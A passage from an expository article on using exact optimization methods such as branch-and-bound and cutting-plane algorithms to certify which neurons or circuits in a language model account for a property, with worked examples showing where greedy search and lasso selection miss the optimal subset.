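# Exact combinatorial optimization as a way to certify interpretability findings

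## What is being searched for when researchers locate a component of a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Much of the work involves searching a model for a few parts that account for a particular property or behaviour. Combinatorial optimization is the branch of mathematics concerned with picking the best option from a finite but enormous number of them, and its exact methods return a best choice together with a proof that no better one exists. These methods are relevant to interpretability because locating a component means choosing a subset of the model's parts. A researcher who reports three neurons has chosen them from thousands, and the choice is interesting mainly if the other choices were worse.

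### The parts of a model

Most of the models in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately. The hidden units of an MLP are its neurons. Later chapters follow *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) in using "neuron" only for the values immediately after the MLP's nonlinear function. A neuron has one activation, a single number, at each token, and it adds that activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

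Many neurons seem to have more than one function, which makes them a less natural unit to search over. Anthropic (2023) gives the standard example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers began using sparse autoencoders to get around this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the model being studied. It rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a long learned list, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero for any one input. Each direction is a learned feature, and researchers hope that features match single concepts better than neurons do. However, Dunefsky and Chlenski point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that such a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, so even a short list of features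 can involve a great many neurons.

Researchers still disagree about which unit to prefer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that sparse-autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons for locating the variables a model computes with. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the early evidence for tangled neurons was misread. The choice of unit changes the list of candidates, but the search over that list has the same form.

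Connections can also count as components. A connection, or edge, links two parts of a model when one takes as input what the other has added to the residual stream. Here, "component" means anything a researcher can select or leave out, including neurons, heads, learned features and edges.

### Claims that neurons encode a property

Researchers often claim that a particular set of k neurons encodes a property P. They usually test such a claim with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. To look for a French neuron, for example, a researcher records one layer's activations on passages in several languages, fits a linear classifier to the labels "French" and "not French", and tests it on new passages. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero coefficients, so it can use at most k components.

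Gurnee and colleagues fitted such probes for over 100 properties in seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models. With k = 1, they found neurons that were active almost only on French text. Fixing one of these neurons at zero in the smallest model raised its prediction loss on French sequences by 8% on average and barely affected its loss on other languages. Other properties needed more than one neuron. For the phrase "social security", they show three neurons in the same layer that each also fire on many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed, so detecting the phrase can be attributed only to the group, not to any single neuron in it.

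Written out, the problem behind such a claim is this. A layer has d neurons. For a set S of at most k of them, let L(S) be the lowest loss that any linear classifier restricted to S can reach on the labelled data. Then

find S with |S| ≤ k that makes L(S) as small as possible.

Statisticians call this best-subset selection. Fitting the classifier for a given S is routine, and the difficulty lies in choosing S.

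### Claims that a circuit performs a task

The other kind of claim is about use, and takes the form "this circuit performs task T". A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is said to carry out a given behaviour. A much-studied task is indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

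Researchers test circuits by patching, or replacing the activations of components with other values and observing the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version as three runs of the model. The first uses the original prompt. The second uses an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information, for instance one with different names. The third repeats one of these runs, but the researcher replaces a component's activation with its activation from the other run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. To test a whole circuit, researchers patch everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

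That last quantity is faithfulness: how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is switched off or replaced. Mueller and colleagues compute it as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the margin by which the right answer outscores the answer to the altered prompt, N is the full model, C is the circuit and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component patched. Suppose the full model favours "Mary" by 4 points, the empty circuit leans the other way at −1, and the circuit manages 3. Then f = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. *MechRL* (2026) builds a similar scale from the divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities, again with 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for a perfect match.

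The result depends on several decisions that are easy to overlook. Researchers can patch in zeros, averages, or activations from other inputs, and Makou and colleagues note that this choice may change which circuit is found. They also distinguish keeping only the selected edges from keeping every outgoing edge of any component with a selected outgoing edge. In their experiments, the looser practice raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

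Mueller and colleagues add that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different aims, finding the parts of a model that help performance and finding all the parts that affect it, including those that hurt it. They therefore propose two scores based on the curve of f over a range of circuit sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under that curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better.

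Once someone has fixed all this, the remaining problem is again to choose a subset, either the most faithful circuit with at most k edges or the smallest circuit that is faithful enough. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), an account of an open competition on such problems, describes the goal as a "minimal set of model components" necessary for a behaviour. Calling a set minimal is a strong claim because it also covers all the sets that nobody tried.

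### How many subsets there are

Pythia 70M, the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has six layers of 2,048 neurons each, or 12,288 in total. One layer contains about 2.1 million pairs of neurons, 1,429,559,296 triples and about 3 × 10¹⁴ groups of five. For a single property, a computer that fitted a thousand probes a second would need sixteen or seventeen days to test every triple in that layer, and more than nine thousand years to test every group of five.

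Circuits are harder to search for because their size is usually not fixed in advance. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model and a standard test case, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Each can be in or out of the circuit, which gives 2¹⁵⁶ subsets, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶, not counting choices of individual edges. Testing each subset requires running the model on a set of prompts.

Gurnee and colleagues note that best-subset selection is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only moderately with its size. Because NP-hardness describes the worst case, the instances researchers care about may still be manageable, and Gurnee and colleagues did solve some exactly for small k.

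### The usual shortcuts

In practice, most researchers don't solve the subset problem as stated. They solve an easier one and hope that the answers agree.

The simplest shortcut is to score each component separately and keep the k highest-scoring ones. A neuron's score may be the difference between its average activation with and without the property, or the mutual information between its activation and the label (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). An edge's score is often an estimate of the effect of patching it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, describes attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate this effect for every edge in one forward and one backward pass.

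Greedy search chooses the subset step by step and never reverses a step. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a removal version, which starts with the whole model, goes through the components in some order, and drops each one whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. The addition version starts at the output and works backwards, adding the highest-scoring edges that feed into the part of the circuit already built. Gurnee and colleagues use a method similar to the removal version for probes, which they call adaptive thresholding. They fit a probe, keep the k neurons with the largest coefficients, refit on those, and repeat with a smaller k.

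An L1 penalty instead adds a term to the loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This pushes many coefficients to exactly zero and keeps the fitting problem convex, so a standard optimizer can solve it. The penalty is only a substitute for counting the nonzero coefficients, and a solution with a smaller penalty can have more of them.

The last shortcut is a learned mask. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022) studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model, with 1,300 hidden units. They looked for the units responsible for choosing a singular or plural verb, and for choosing "he" or "she" after the name of a profession. Their intervention replaces the hidden state h with (1 − m)h + mb, where b holds learned replacement values and m has a 1 for each unit to alter and a 0 for the rest.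 Trying every combination of ones and zeros was infeasible, so during training they let the entries of m take values between 0 and 1, which makes gradient descent possible, and penalised the expected number of non-zero entries. They rounded the entries after training. The method needed on average 5.7 units for verbs and 5.3 for pronouns, and altering those units reversed the model's choice in 91.5% and 93.9% of cases respectively.

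This is a good result, and a shortcut was enough to establish it. A handful of units can flip most of the predictions, which can be confirmed by testing those units, without a proof of optimality. But there are about 31 trillion ways to choose five units out of 1,300, and the experiment doesn't show whether three units would have been enough or whether a different five would have done better.

A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to falsehood, using a dataset of true and false factual completions. Sparse probes did badly, but performance kept improving as the probes used more neurons, and the best layer reached 90% accuracy at about 1,024 neurons. Perhaps no small group of neurons encodes falsehood, or perhaps one does and the search missed it. Gurnee and colleagues favour the first explanation and suspect that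 the large probe was detecting something like how unexpected the completion was, given the model's predictions. That seems plausible, but a heuristic search would give a low score in either case.

### What an exact method adds

An exact method is an algorithm that, if it runs to the end, returns a best subset and a certificate, which is a proof that no other subset is better. It avoids trying every subset by proving that whole groups of them cannot beat the best one found so far. If the solver stops early, it can still report the optimality gap, which is the difference between the value of the best solution found and the proven limit on what any solution could reach.

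An exact search would make a failure to find falsehood neurons informative. If a search over a full layer returned a poor probe for k = 5, it would show that no five neurons in that layer give a better linear classifier on that data. Gurnee and colleagues give a related reason for wanting optimal probes. When neurons are chosen by a ranking and the probe scores badly, the cause may be either the ranking or the classifier, and a guaranteed optimal selection rules out the ranking.

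The certificate proves only that a subset is optimal for the stated objective, and that subset may still misdescribe the model. One possible reason is the data. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a dataset that contains only the names of politicians and of other people cannot separate neurons for politicians from neurons for politics in general, so the best subset for those labels may be the wrong one for the concept. Another is preliminary filtering, which limits the components the search can consider. Gurnee and colleagues filter neurons by average difference before running their exact method, so the proof does not cover neurons removed at that stage.

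A probe measures correlation, so it can also find information that a model encodes but doesn't use. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off individual neurons that predicted facts about people, such as gender or occupation, the model's ability to answer questions about those facts hardly suffered. Proving that such a neuron was the best single predictor in its layer would not have changed that result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic worry that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An exact solver would find a best subset in a random network too.

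Optimizing a circuit's total score exactly does not necessarily make the circuit more faithful. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, gave every edge an attribution score and then chose edges by integer programming, an exact method in which 0-or-1 variables mark which edges are selected. In early experiments, the chosen edges had a clearly higher total score than those chosen by greedy selection, but the circuits were not significantly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues put this down to the scores, which only approximate how much each edge matters.

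## How does an exact solver prove that no better subset exists?

To discard a whole group of subsets at once, an exact solver needs a lower bound on their losses, a number that none of those losses can fall below. The first step in getting such a bound is to rewrite best-subset selection in a form that optimization software can handle.

### A 0/1 variable for every neuron

Take the search for French neurons again. A researcher has n labelled examples. On example i, neuron j has activation xᵢⱼ, and the label yᵢ is 1 for French and −1 for anything else. The probe computes a score for each example, b + Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ, where wⱼ is the coefficient of neuron j and b is a constant, and it predicts French when the score is positive. Each neuron also gets a variable sⱼ, which is 1 if the neuron is selected and 0 if it is left out. The version of the problem that Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2021),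 in *Sparse classification*, solve is then

minimise Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, b + Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ) + (1/2γ) Σⱼ wⱼ²

subject to sⱼ ∈ {0, 1}, Σⱼ sⱼ ≤ k, and wⱼ = 0 whenever sⱼ = 0.

Here ℓ(y, u) is the loss on one example with label y and score u. Logistic regression uses log(1 + e^(−yu)), which is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows as the score moves toward the wrong label. Support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yu). Both losses are convex, meaning the graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points, so an optimizer that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The second sum is the ridge term, which penalises large coefficients. Its weight is 1/(2γ), so a smaller γ means a stronger penalty.

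The problem is NP-hard only because of the limit on the number of neurons. *Feature selection in linear SVMs via a hard cardinality constraint* (2024) notes that training a linear support vector machine without this limit takes polynomial time. Convex optimization relies on moving gradually from one allowed solution to another, but the 0/1 condition rules out the solutions in between. With k = 1, for example, a solution can use neuron A or neuron B, but not half of each.

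### Relaxing the condition

A relaxation puts those in-between points back by letting each sⱼ take any value from 0 to 1. Every real subset is still allowed, so the lowest loss can only fall or stay the same. The relaxed minimum is therefore a lower bound on the loss of every real subset. The relaxed problem is also convex, so it is faster to solve than the original.

The bound's usefulness depends on how the formulation links wⱼ to sⱼ. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, use the constraint −Msⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ Msⱼ for some large constant M. When every sⱼ is 0 or 1, this forces the coefficients of unselected neurons to zero, and it keeps the best solution feasible as long as M is at least as large as that solution's biggest coefficient in absolute value. When sⱼ can be fractional, the constraint is very loose. If M = 10, a coefficient of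 0.5 needs only sⱼ = 0.05, so a limit of k = 3 on the sum of the sⱼ allows sixty neurons with coefficients of 0.5 each. The lower bound for three neurons is then in effect the loss of a probe with sixty, which may be far below what any three neurons can achieve.

Bertsimas and Van Parys (2020), in *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression*, show that this relaxation caps each coefficient at M and the sum of absolute coefficients at Mk. The cap on the sum is an L1 constraint, so the exact method uses the familiar shortcut to get a bound, which they describe as not very tight. A smaller M would tighten the bound, but an M that is too small excludes the true answer.

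The perspective relaxation is usually better. It replaces wⱼ² in the ridge term with wⱼ²/sⱼ, and requires wⱼ = 0 when sⱼ = 0. The term stays the same for a fully selected neuron. For the neuron with wⱼ = 0.5 and sⱼ = 0.05, it rises from 0.25 to 5, so selecting a small fraction of many neurons adds a large penalty. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026) explain in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* that solvers for sparse linear models have come to rely on this relaxation because the bounds from M alone are often loose and slow the search.

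### Branch-and-bound

A single relaxation rarely proves that no better subset exists, so branch-and-bound splits the problem. The solver picks a neuron, requires it in one branch and forbids it in the other, relaxes the remaining variables in each branch, and compares the resulting bounds with the best actual subset found so far.

Suppose a layer has 2,048 neurons, k is 3, and a quick heuristic has already found three neurons with a loss of 0.30. The solver branches on neuron 7.

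- Without neuron 7, the relaxation gives 0.34. Every triple that lacks neuron 7 therefore has a loss of at least 0.34, which is worse than 0.30. The solver discards the branch, and 1,427,465,215 triples go with it.
- With neuron 7, the relaxation gives 0.25. A triple in this branch might beat 0.30, so the solver has to explore it. There are 2,094,081 candidates left.

No triple can now have a loss below 0.25, the lowest bound among the branches still open. The optimality gap is (0.30 − 0.25)/0.30, or about 17%. Nobody has found a triple with a loss of 0.25, and there may be none with a loss close to that.

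The solver next splits the open branch on neuron 12, and the two relaxations give 0.31 and 0.33. Both are above 0.30, so it discards both branches. No branches remain, so the original triple is optimal. In this run the solver never improved on the heuristic's answer, and all its work went into the proof. In another run it might have found a triple at 0.28, which would have replaced 0.30 as the value to beat and made later branches easier to discard. If the bounds stay low, the solver may have to examine an enormous number of branches.

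The argument fails if the solver overstates a bound, which can easily happen because solvers for large relaxations work by successive approximation. Liu and colleagues point out that the value at any intermediate step is at or above the relaxation's true minimum, so it cannot serve as a lower bound. If the true minimum for a branch is 0.29 and the solver stops early at 0.31, it will discard a branch that might contain a better triple than the one at 0.30. The solver can avoid this error by taking its lower bound from the relaxation's dual, a companion maximisation problem whose value at any permitted point is at most the relaxation's minimum. In *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, Liu and Lodi (2026) compute such a bound at each branch and discard the branch only when the bound reaches the best loss so far.

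Liu and Lodi also use the same tree to find which other subsets are nearly as good. The solver discards a branch only if its bound exceeds (1 + ε) times the best loss, and it stores every subset whose loss is within that limit. With ε = 5% and a best loss of 0.30, the limit is 0.315, so the earlier branch with a bound of 0.31 would stay open. If the run finishes, it gives a complete list of the near-optimal subsets. Interpretability researchers have good reason to want this list, because a claim that three particular neurons encode French means something different if forty other triples do almost as well.

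### The cutting-plane method

Bertsimas and colleagues get their bounds differently. They remove the coefficients from the problem and search only over the selection s = (s₁, s₂, …). Let c(s) be the lowest value of the objective, including the ridge term, when the probe may use only the neurons selected by s. Computing c(s) for one subset means fitting an ordinary probe to at most k neurons. The hard part is learning something about all the other subsets from that one fit.

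The dual problem makes this possible. To derive it, they treat the score of each example as a separate variable zᵢ and attach a multiplier αᵢ to any mismatch between zᵢ and b + Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ. The minimisation then splits into three independent parts. The part for the scores depends only on the loss function. The part for the coefficients has the solution wⱼ = −γ Σᵢ αᵢxᵢⱼ for each selected neuron. The part for the constant b has a finite minimum only if the αᵢ sum to zero. Writing rⱼ for Σᵢ αᵢxᵢⱼ, the result is

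c(s) = max over α with Σᵢ αᵢ = 0 of [ −Σᵢ ℓ̂(yᵢ, αᵢ) − (γ/2) Σⱼ sⱼrⱼ² ].

The function ℓ̂(y, α), called the conjugate of the loss, is the largest value of uα − ℓ(y, u) over all scores u. For the hinge loss, it equals yα when yα is between −1 and 0, and is infinite otherwise.

At the maximum, the multiplier αᵢ is the slope of the loss at the score of example i. With logistic loss, its absolute value is the probability that the fitted probe assigns to the wrong label, so it is near zero on examples that the probe classifies correctly and confidently. The αᵢ are thus the probe's signed remaining errors, and rⱼ measures how closely the activations of neuron j track them.

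For any fixed α, the expression in brackets is linear in s. A maximum of linear functions is always convex, so c is convex in s, and the formula makes sense for fractional s as well. Its gradient is

∂c/∂sⱼ = −(γ/2) rⱼ²,

with rⱼ computed from the best α for the current s. One fit on k neurons therefore gives the slope for every neuron in the layer, including those the probe didn't use, at the price of one weighted sum per neuron. The slope is never positive, as one would expect, because allowing the probe another neuron cannot make its best fit worse.

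A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. If sᵗ is the t-th subset the solver has tried, then for every subset s,

c(s) ≥ c(sᵗ) − (γ/2) Σⱼ rⱼ² (sⱼ − sⱼᵗ).

This inequality is called a cut. It implies, for example, that adding neuron j to the current subset can lower the loss by at most (γ/2)rⱼ². It holds even for subsets that share no neurons with sᵗ, though it may be very loose for them.

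The solver collects the cuts and looks for the subset that appears most promising under all of them together. It does so with an integer program:

minimise η subject to

η ≥ c(sⁱ) − (γ/2) Σⱼ (rⱼⁱ)² (sⱼ − sⱼⁱ) for i = 1, …, t,

Σⱼ sⱼ ≤ k, and sⱼ ∈ {0, 1}.

The superscript i marks quantities from the i-th subset tried, and η is the estimated loss. The program contains one linear inequality, or cut, for each subset tried so far, but no activations, labels or coefficients. Its solution gives the next subset to test, sᵗ⁺¹, and a value ηᵗ⁺¹. Since the true loss of every subset satisfies all the cuts, no subset can have a loss below ηᵗ⁺¹. The solver then fits a probe to the new subset to find its true loss, c(sᵗ⁺¹). If this is higher than ηᵗ⁺¹, the solver adds a cut at that subset and repeats. If the two are equal, it stops, because no other subset can have a lower loss.

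In an invented example with four neurons and k = 2, the solver starts with A and B and finds a loss of 0.40, with slopes of −0.10, −0.05, −0.12 and −0.02 for A, B, C and D. The first cut is η ≥ 0.55 − 0.10s_A − 0.05s_B − 0.12s_C − 0.02s_D. The lowest bound it gives for any pair is 0.33, for A and C. The solver fits that pair and finds a true loss of 0.35, with slopes of −0.11, −0.04, −0.08 and −0.01. The second cut is η ≥ 0.54 − 0.11s_A − 0.04s_B − 0.08s_C − 0.01s_D.

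| Pair | Bound from first cut | Bound from second cut | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| A, C | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A, D | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| B, C | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B, D | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| C, D | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The integer program returns A and C again, with η = 0.35. This equals the pair's true loss, so the search ends. The solver fitted two probes and proved that none of the other four pairs could have a lower loss.

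The same reasoning shows why the method always finishes. If the integer program returns a subset the solver has already tried, the cut made there forces η to be at least that subset's true loss, and the stopping rule applies. Since the number of subsets is finite, the solver must eventually stop. That number is enormous, however, and Bertsimas and Van Parys acknowledge that the number of cuts can grow exponentially in the worst case. Each integer program is also a hard problem, which commercial software solves by branch-and-bound. In practice, the solver adds cuts to a single tree as it finds new subsets, instead of building a new tree each time.

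Bertsimas and colleagues also found a faster way to make cuts. Any α that sums to zero gives a valid lower bound on c(s), so an error in α weakens a cut without making it false. They therefore estimate α from random subsamples, typically a tenth of the examples drawn ten times, and do the full calculation only when the resulting cut fails to improve on the existing bound. On the hardest instances, this reduced the running time by a factor of two to ten.

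If the relaxation of this problem has a solution made up entirely of zeros and ones, that solution is optimal, and Bertsimas and Van Parys prove that a single cut at that point is enough to confirm it. According to Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, in their review *Sparse regression* (2019), the relaxation has such a solution when there is a clear gap between the k largest values of rⱼ² and the rest, which is very likely when the candidate variables are statistically independent. But the neurons of a layer need not be independent. Two neurons with nearly identical activations have nearly identical rⱼ², and a solver may need a lot of computation to show which is better.

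### What the ridge term does to the proof

The ridge term tightens the bounds in both methods. In the cutting-plane method, adding neuron j can gain at most (γ/2)rⱼ². With logistic or hinge loss, every αᵢ has absolute value at most 1, so the activations limit rⱼ, and the possible gain shrinks towards zero as γ does. Each cut then gives a bound close to the loss already found, even for distant subsets. In branch-and-bound, the perspective relaxation raises the ridge penalty on fractional selections, so it has more effect when that penalty has more weight.

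With 10,000 variables, 1,000 examples and k = 5, Bertsimas and colleagues found that the number of cuts and the running time both rose sharply as γ increased. They explain this by considering extreme values of γ. As γ approaches zero, the best coefficients are all zero, so there is no choice left to make. As γ grows without limit, the problem can become ill-posed.

But a stronger ridge term can also change which triple is best. Suppose one triple reaches a classification loss of 0.20 with squared coefficients that sum to 8, and another reaches 0.24 with a sum of 2. With a ridge weight of 0.001, the totals are 0.208 and 0.242, so the first triple is better. With a weight of 0.01, they are 0.28 and 0.26, so the second is better (refitting the coefficients would change these totals somewhat). A solver could correctly certify either triple, depending on the weight, but the certificate would only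 prove that the triple minimizes the loss plus that particular ridge penalty. It wouldn't show which triple separates the labels best when the coefficients aren't penalized.

The scale of the activations matters for the same reason. A neuron with small activations needs a larger coefficient to have the same influence on the score, so the ridge term penalizes it more. In their synthetic tests, Bertsimas and colleagues first rescale every variable to unit variance. Skipping this step with neurons may change which subset is certified.

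A ridge term is worth having for statistical reasons anyway. According to *Sparse regression*, it helps with correlated variables, reduces the influence of noise, and stabilises subset selection, which can otherwise give quite different answers after small changes in the data. The usual advice is to choose γ by cross-validation, which tests how well probes with different values of γ predict examples held out from the fit. This seems right to me only in that prediction should determine γ, and the best value may be one for which the solver runs out of time.

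Mathematicians have also looked for tighter bounds that don't require a larger ridge weight. *Rank-one Convexification for Sparse Regression* (2019) notes that perspective relaxations may be too weak when the ridge weight is small, and derives stronger ones that still give good approximations when it is zero. *Sparsity-Cone SDP Relaxations and Applications to Variable Fixing for Sparse Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that its relaxation of sparse ridge regression is always at least as tight as the standard perspective one. These methods don't change the original problem, but they require solving more complex convex problems. The second method uses semidefinite programs, in which the unknown is a matrix. Bertsimas and Van Parys avoided a large program of this type because such programs are hard to solve in practice.

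### Stopping before the end

Many runs end at a time limit. Bertsimas and colleagues ran one set of tests with 5,000 variables and 1,000 examples. The solver finished in under twelve minutes for k = 15, but for k = 20 it was still running after half an hour, with a gap of 40% to 46% depending on the version.

A solver stopped early still returns a subset and a valid lower bound on the best possible loss. In the branch-and-bound example, a solver stopped at the 17% gap would have proved that no triple has a loss below 0.25, so the triple it had found, with a loss of 0.30, is within 0.05 of the best. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder stress this as an advantage over heuristics. The bounds on discarded branches also remain valid. Every triple without neuron 7 has a loss of at least 0.34, so any triple that matches or beats 0.30 must contain neuron 7, though the solver hasn't established which two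 neurons belong with it.

A subset can be optimal even when the gap is large. Bertsimas and colleagues observed that their algorithm found the optimal subset quickly and spent much of its time raising the lower bound, as in the example where the first triple turned out to be the best. The gap also depends on how tight the solver's bounds are and how fast it computes them. Liu and Lodi ran several solvers on a dataset of customer transactions with 4,735 variables and k = 10. After three hours, the commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK still had gaps of 100%, which on the usual definition means a lower bound of zero, and 0.52%, respectively. Liu and Lodi's own solver closed the gap in 52 seconds.

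A lower bound may be enough to support a negative claim, such as that no small group of neurons encodes falsehood. If a useful probe must have a loss of 0.20 or less, a solver that has raised its lower bound to 0.25 under the chosen ridge penalty can stop without finding the best subset. To prove that a particular triple is the best one, the solver must close the gap, at least to within its numerical tolerance. Bertsimas and colleagues set this tolerance at 10⁻⁴ in their regression and classification experiments for *Sparse regression*.

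## When do greedy search and L1 penalties miss the best subset?

A solver can need hours to close the optimality gap, while greedy search and L1 penalties usually return an answer within seconds. The extra time is worthwhile only if the quick answer might be wrong. An example with three neurons shows how that can happen.

### An example with three neurons

Suppose a researcher wants to predict a quantity s that varies from input to input with variance 1. The layer also carries an unrelated quantity u, with variance 4, and some noise e, with variance 1. All three are independent of one another. The activations are:

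- neuron 1: s + u
- neuron 2: u
- neuron 3: s + e

The researcher wants to explain as much of the variance of s as possible with a linear prediction from two neurons. Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is exactly s, so that pair explains all of the variance.

| Neurons used | Variance of s explained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 100% |
| 1 and 3 | 56% |
| 2 and 3 | 50% |

Ranking the neurons by individual score puts neuron 3 first and neuron 1 second. Forward greedy search also starts with neuron 3, then adds neuron 1, which raises the explained variance by about six percentage points. Neuron 2 would add nothing at that step, because neuron 3 contains no u for it to cancel. Both methods therefore choose neurons 3 and 1. The best prediction from that pair, (neuron 1 + 4 × neuron 3)/9, leaves 4/9 of the variance unexplained.

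Neuron 2 is a suppressor, a variable that helps by cancelling the irrelevant part of another variable. It looks worthless until neuron 1 is in the subset, and forward search never includes neuron 1 without neuron 3. More data would not help, since the percentages above are calculated from the true variances and have no sampling error.

The loss can be much larger. If u has variance 100 and e has variance 99, greedy search and the L1 penalty still choose neurons 3 and 1, which now explain about 2% of the variance, while neurons 1 and 2 still explain all of it.

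Greedy removal does find the right pair here. A fit on all three neurons gives them coefficients of 1, −1 and 0, so dropping neuron 3 doesn't increase the error. In a real layer, removal has to start from a fit on thousands of neurons. If there are fewer examples than neurons, many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, and the order of removal becomes partly arbitrary.

### What an L1 penalty does to the same neurons

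Linear regression with an L1 penalty is known as the lasso. Researchers usually rescale each variable to unit variance first, for the same reason as with a ridge term. Writing zⱼ for the rescaled activation of neuron j, the lasso minimises

½ E[(s − Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ)²] + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where E is the average over inputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

When λ is large, every coefficient is zero. Moving wⱼ a tiny distance δ away from zero lowers the error term by δ times the absolute correlation between zⱼ and s, and raises the penalty by λδ. The first neuron to enter as λ falls is therefore the one with the highest correlation. The correlations are 0.45, 0 and 0.71, so neuron 3 enters first, as it does in greedy search. (Without rescaling, covariances would decide the matter, and neurons 1 and 3 would tie.)

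The rest of the path follows from the same condition:

| λ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.327 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.132 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | −1.24 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2.24 | −2.00 | 0 |

Neuron 1 joins neuron 3 when λ drops below 0.327, and neuron 2 joins them below 0.132. The coefficient of neuron 3 then shrinks, but it reaches zero only at λ = 0. No positive value of λ selects exactly neurons 1 and 2, because cancellation requires large coefficients. On the rescaled activations, the absolute coefficients add up to 4.24 for the perfect prediction, compared with 0.88 for the best unpenalised prediction from neurons 1 and 3.

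The table also shows that the penalty shrinks the coefficients of the neurons it keeps. Without a penalty, neuron 3 alone would have a coefficient of 0.71. To exclude neuron 1, λ must be at least 0.327, which cuts that coefficient to 0.38 and the explained variance from 50% to 39%. Refitting the selected neurons without the penalty undoes the shrinkage but doesn't change the selection.

The ridge term can also make an exact search return the wrong pair in this example. If the objective is the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients, neurons 3 and 1 become the optimal pair once λ exceeds about 0.11.

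### When greedy search is safe

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, give a guarantee for forward greedy search that depends on how much variables gain from being together. Let R²(L) be the share of variance that a set L explains. Their submodularity ratio is

g = min over L and S of Σⱼ∈S [R²(L ∪ {j}) − R²(L)] / [R²(L ∪ S) − R²(L)],

where L is any part of the greedy selection and S is any group of up to k other variables. The numerator adds up what the members of S contribute one at a time, and the denominator is what they contribute jointly. Greedy search always reaches at least a fraction 1 − e^(−g) of the best possible R².

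In the three-neuron example, L is neuron 3 and S is neurons 1 and 2. The neurons in S add 1/18 and 0 to R² separately and 1/2 jointly, so g is 1/9. Greedy search is then guaranteed only about 10% of the best R², although it actually gets 56%. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) extends the guarantee from linear regression to a wide class of objectives that includes logistic regression. Its guarantee for simple ranking is only a fraction g/k of the best value.

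Das and Kempe also compared the shortcuts with exhaustive search on three datasets small enough to allow it. One had 15 variables for predicting Boston house prices, another had 29 development indicators for predicting life expectancy in 65 countries, and the last was synthetic, with 29 variables and correlations of 0.6. For subsets of two to eight variables, forward greedy search was optimal or nearly so on all three, while the lasso did somewhat worse and ranking did worst. Greedy search did well even though some variables in the real datasets were almost redundant. It can fail when correlated variables cancel something that hides the target, but strong correlation alone is not enough to make it fail.

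The ratio cannot replace a certificate in a large layer, since finding the minimum means searching over an enormous number of pairs of sets.

### Strong and weak signals

Noise in real data complicates the case for exact selection, because the subset that fits a sample best may fit it partly by chance. Statisticians measure noise relative to signal with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the predictable part of the target divided by the variance of the rest. At an SNR of 1, even a perfect model would explain only half the variance.

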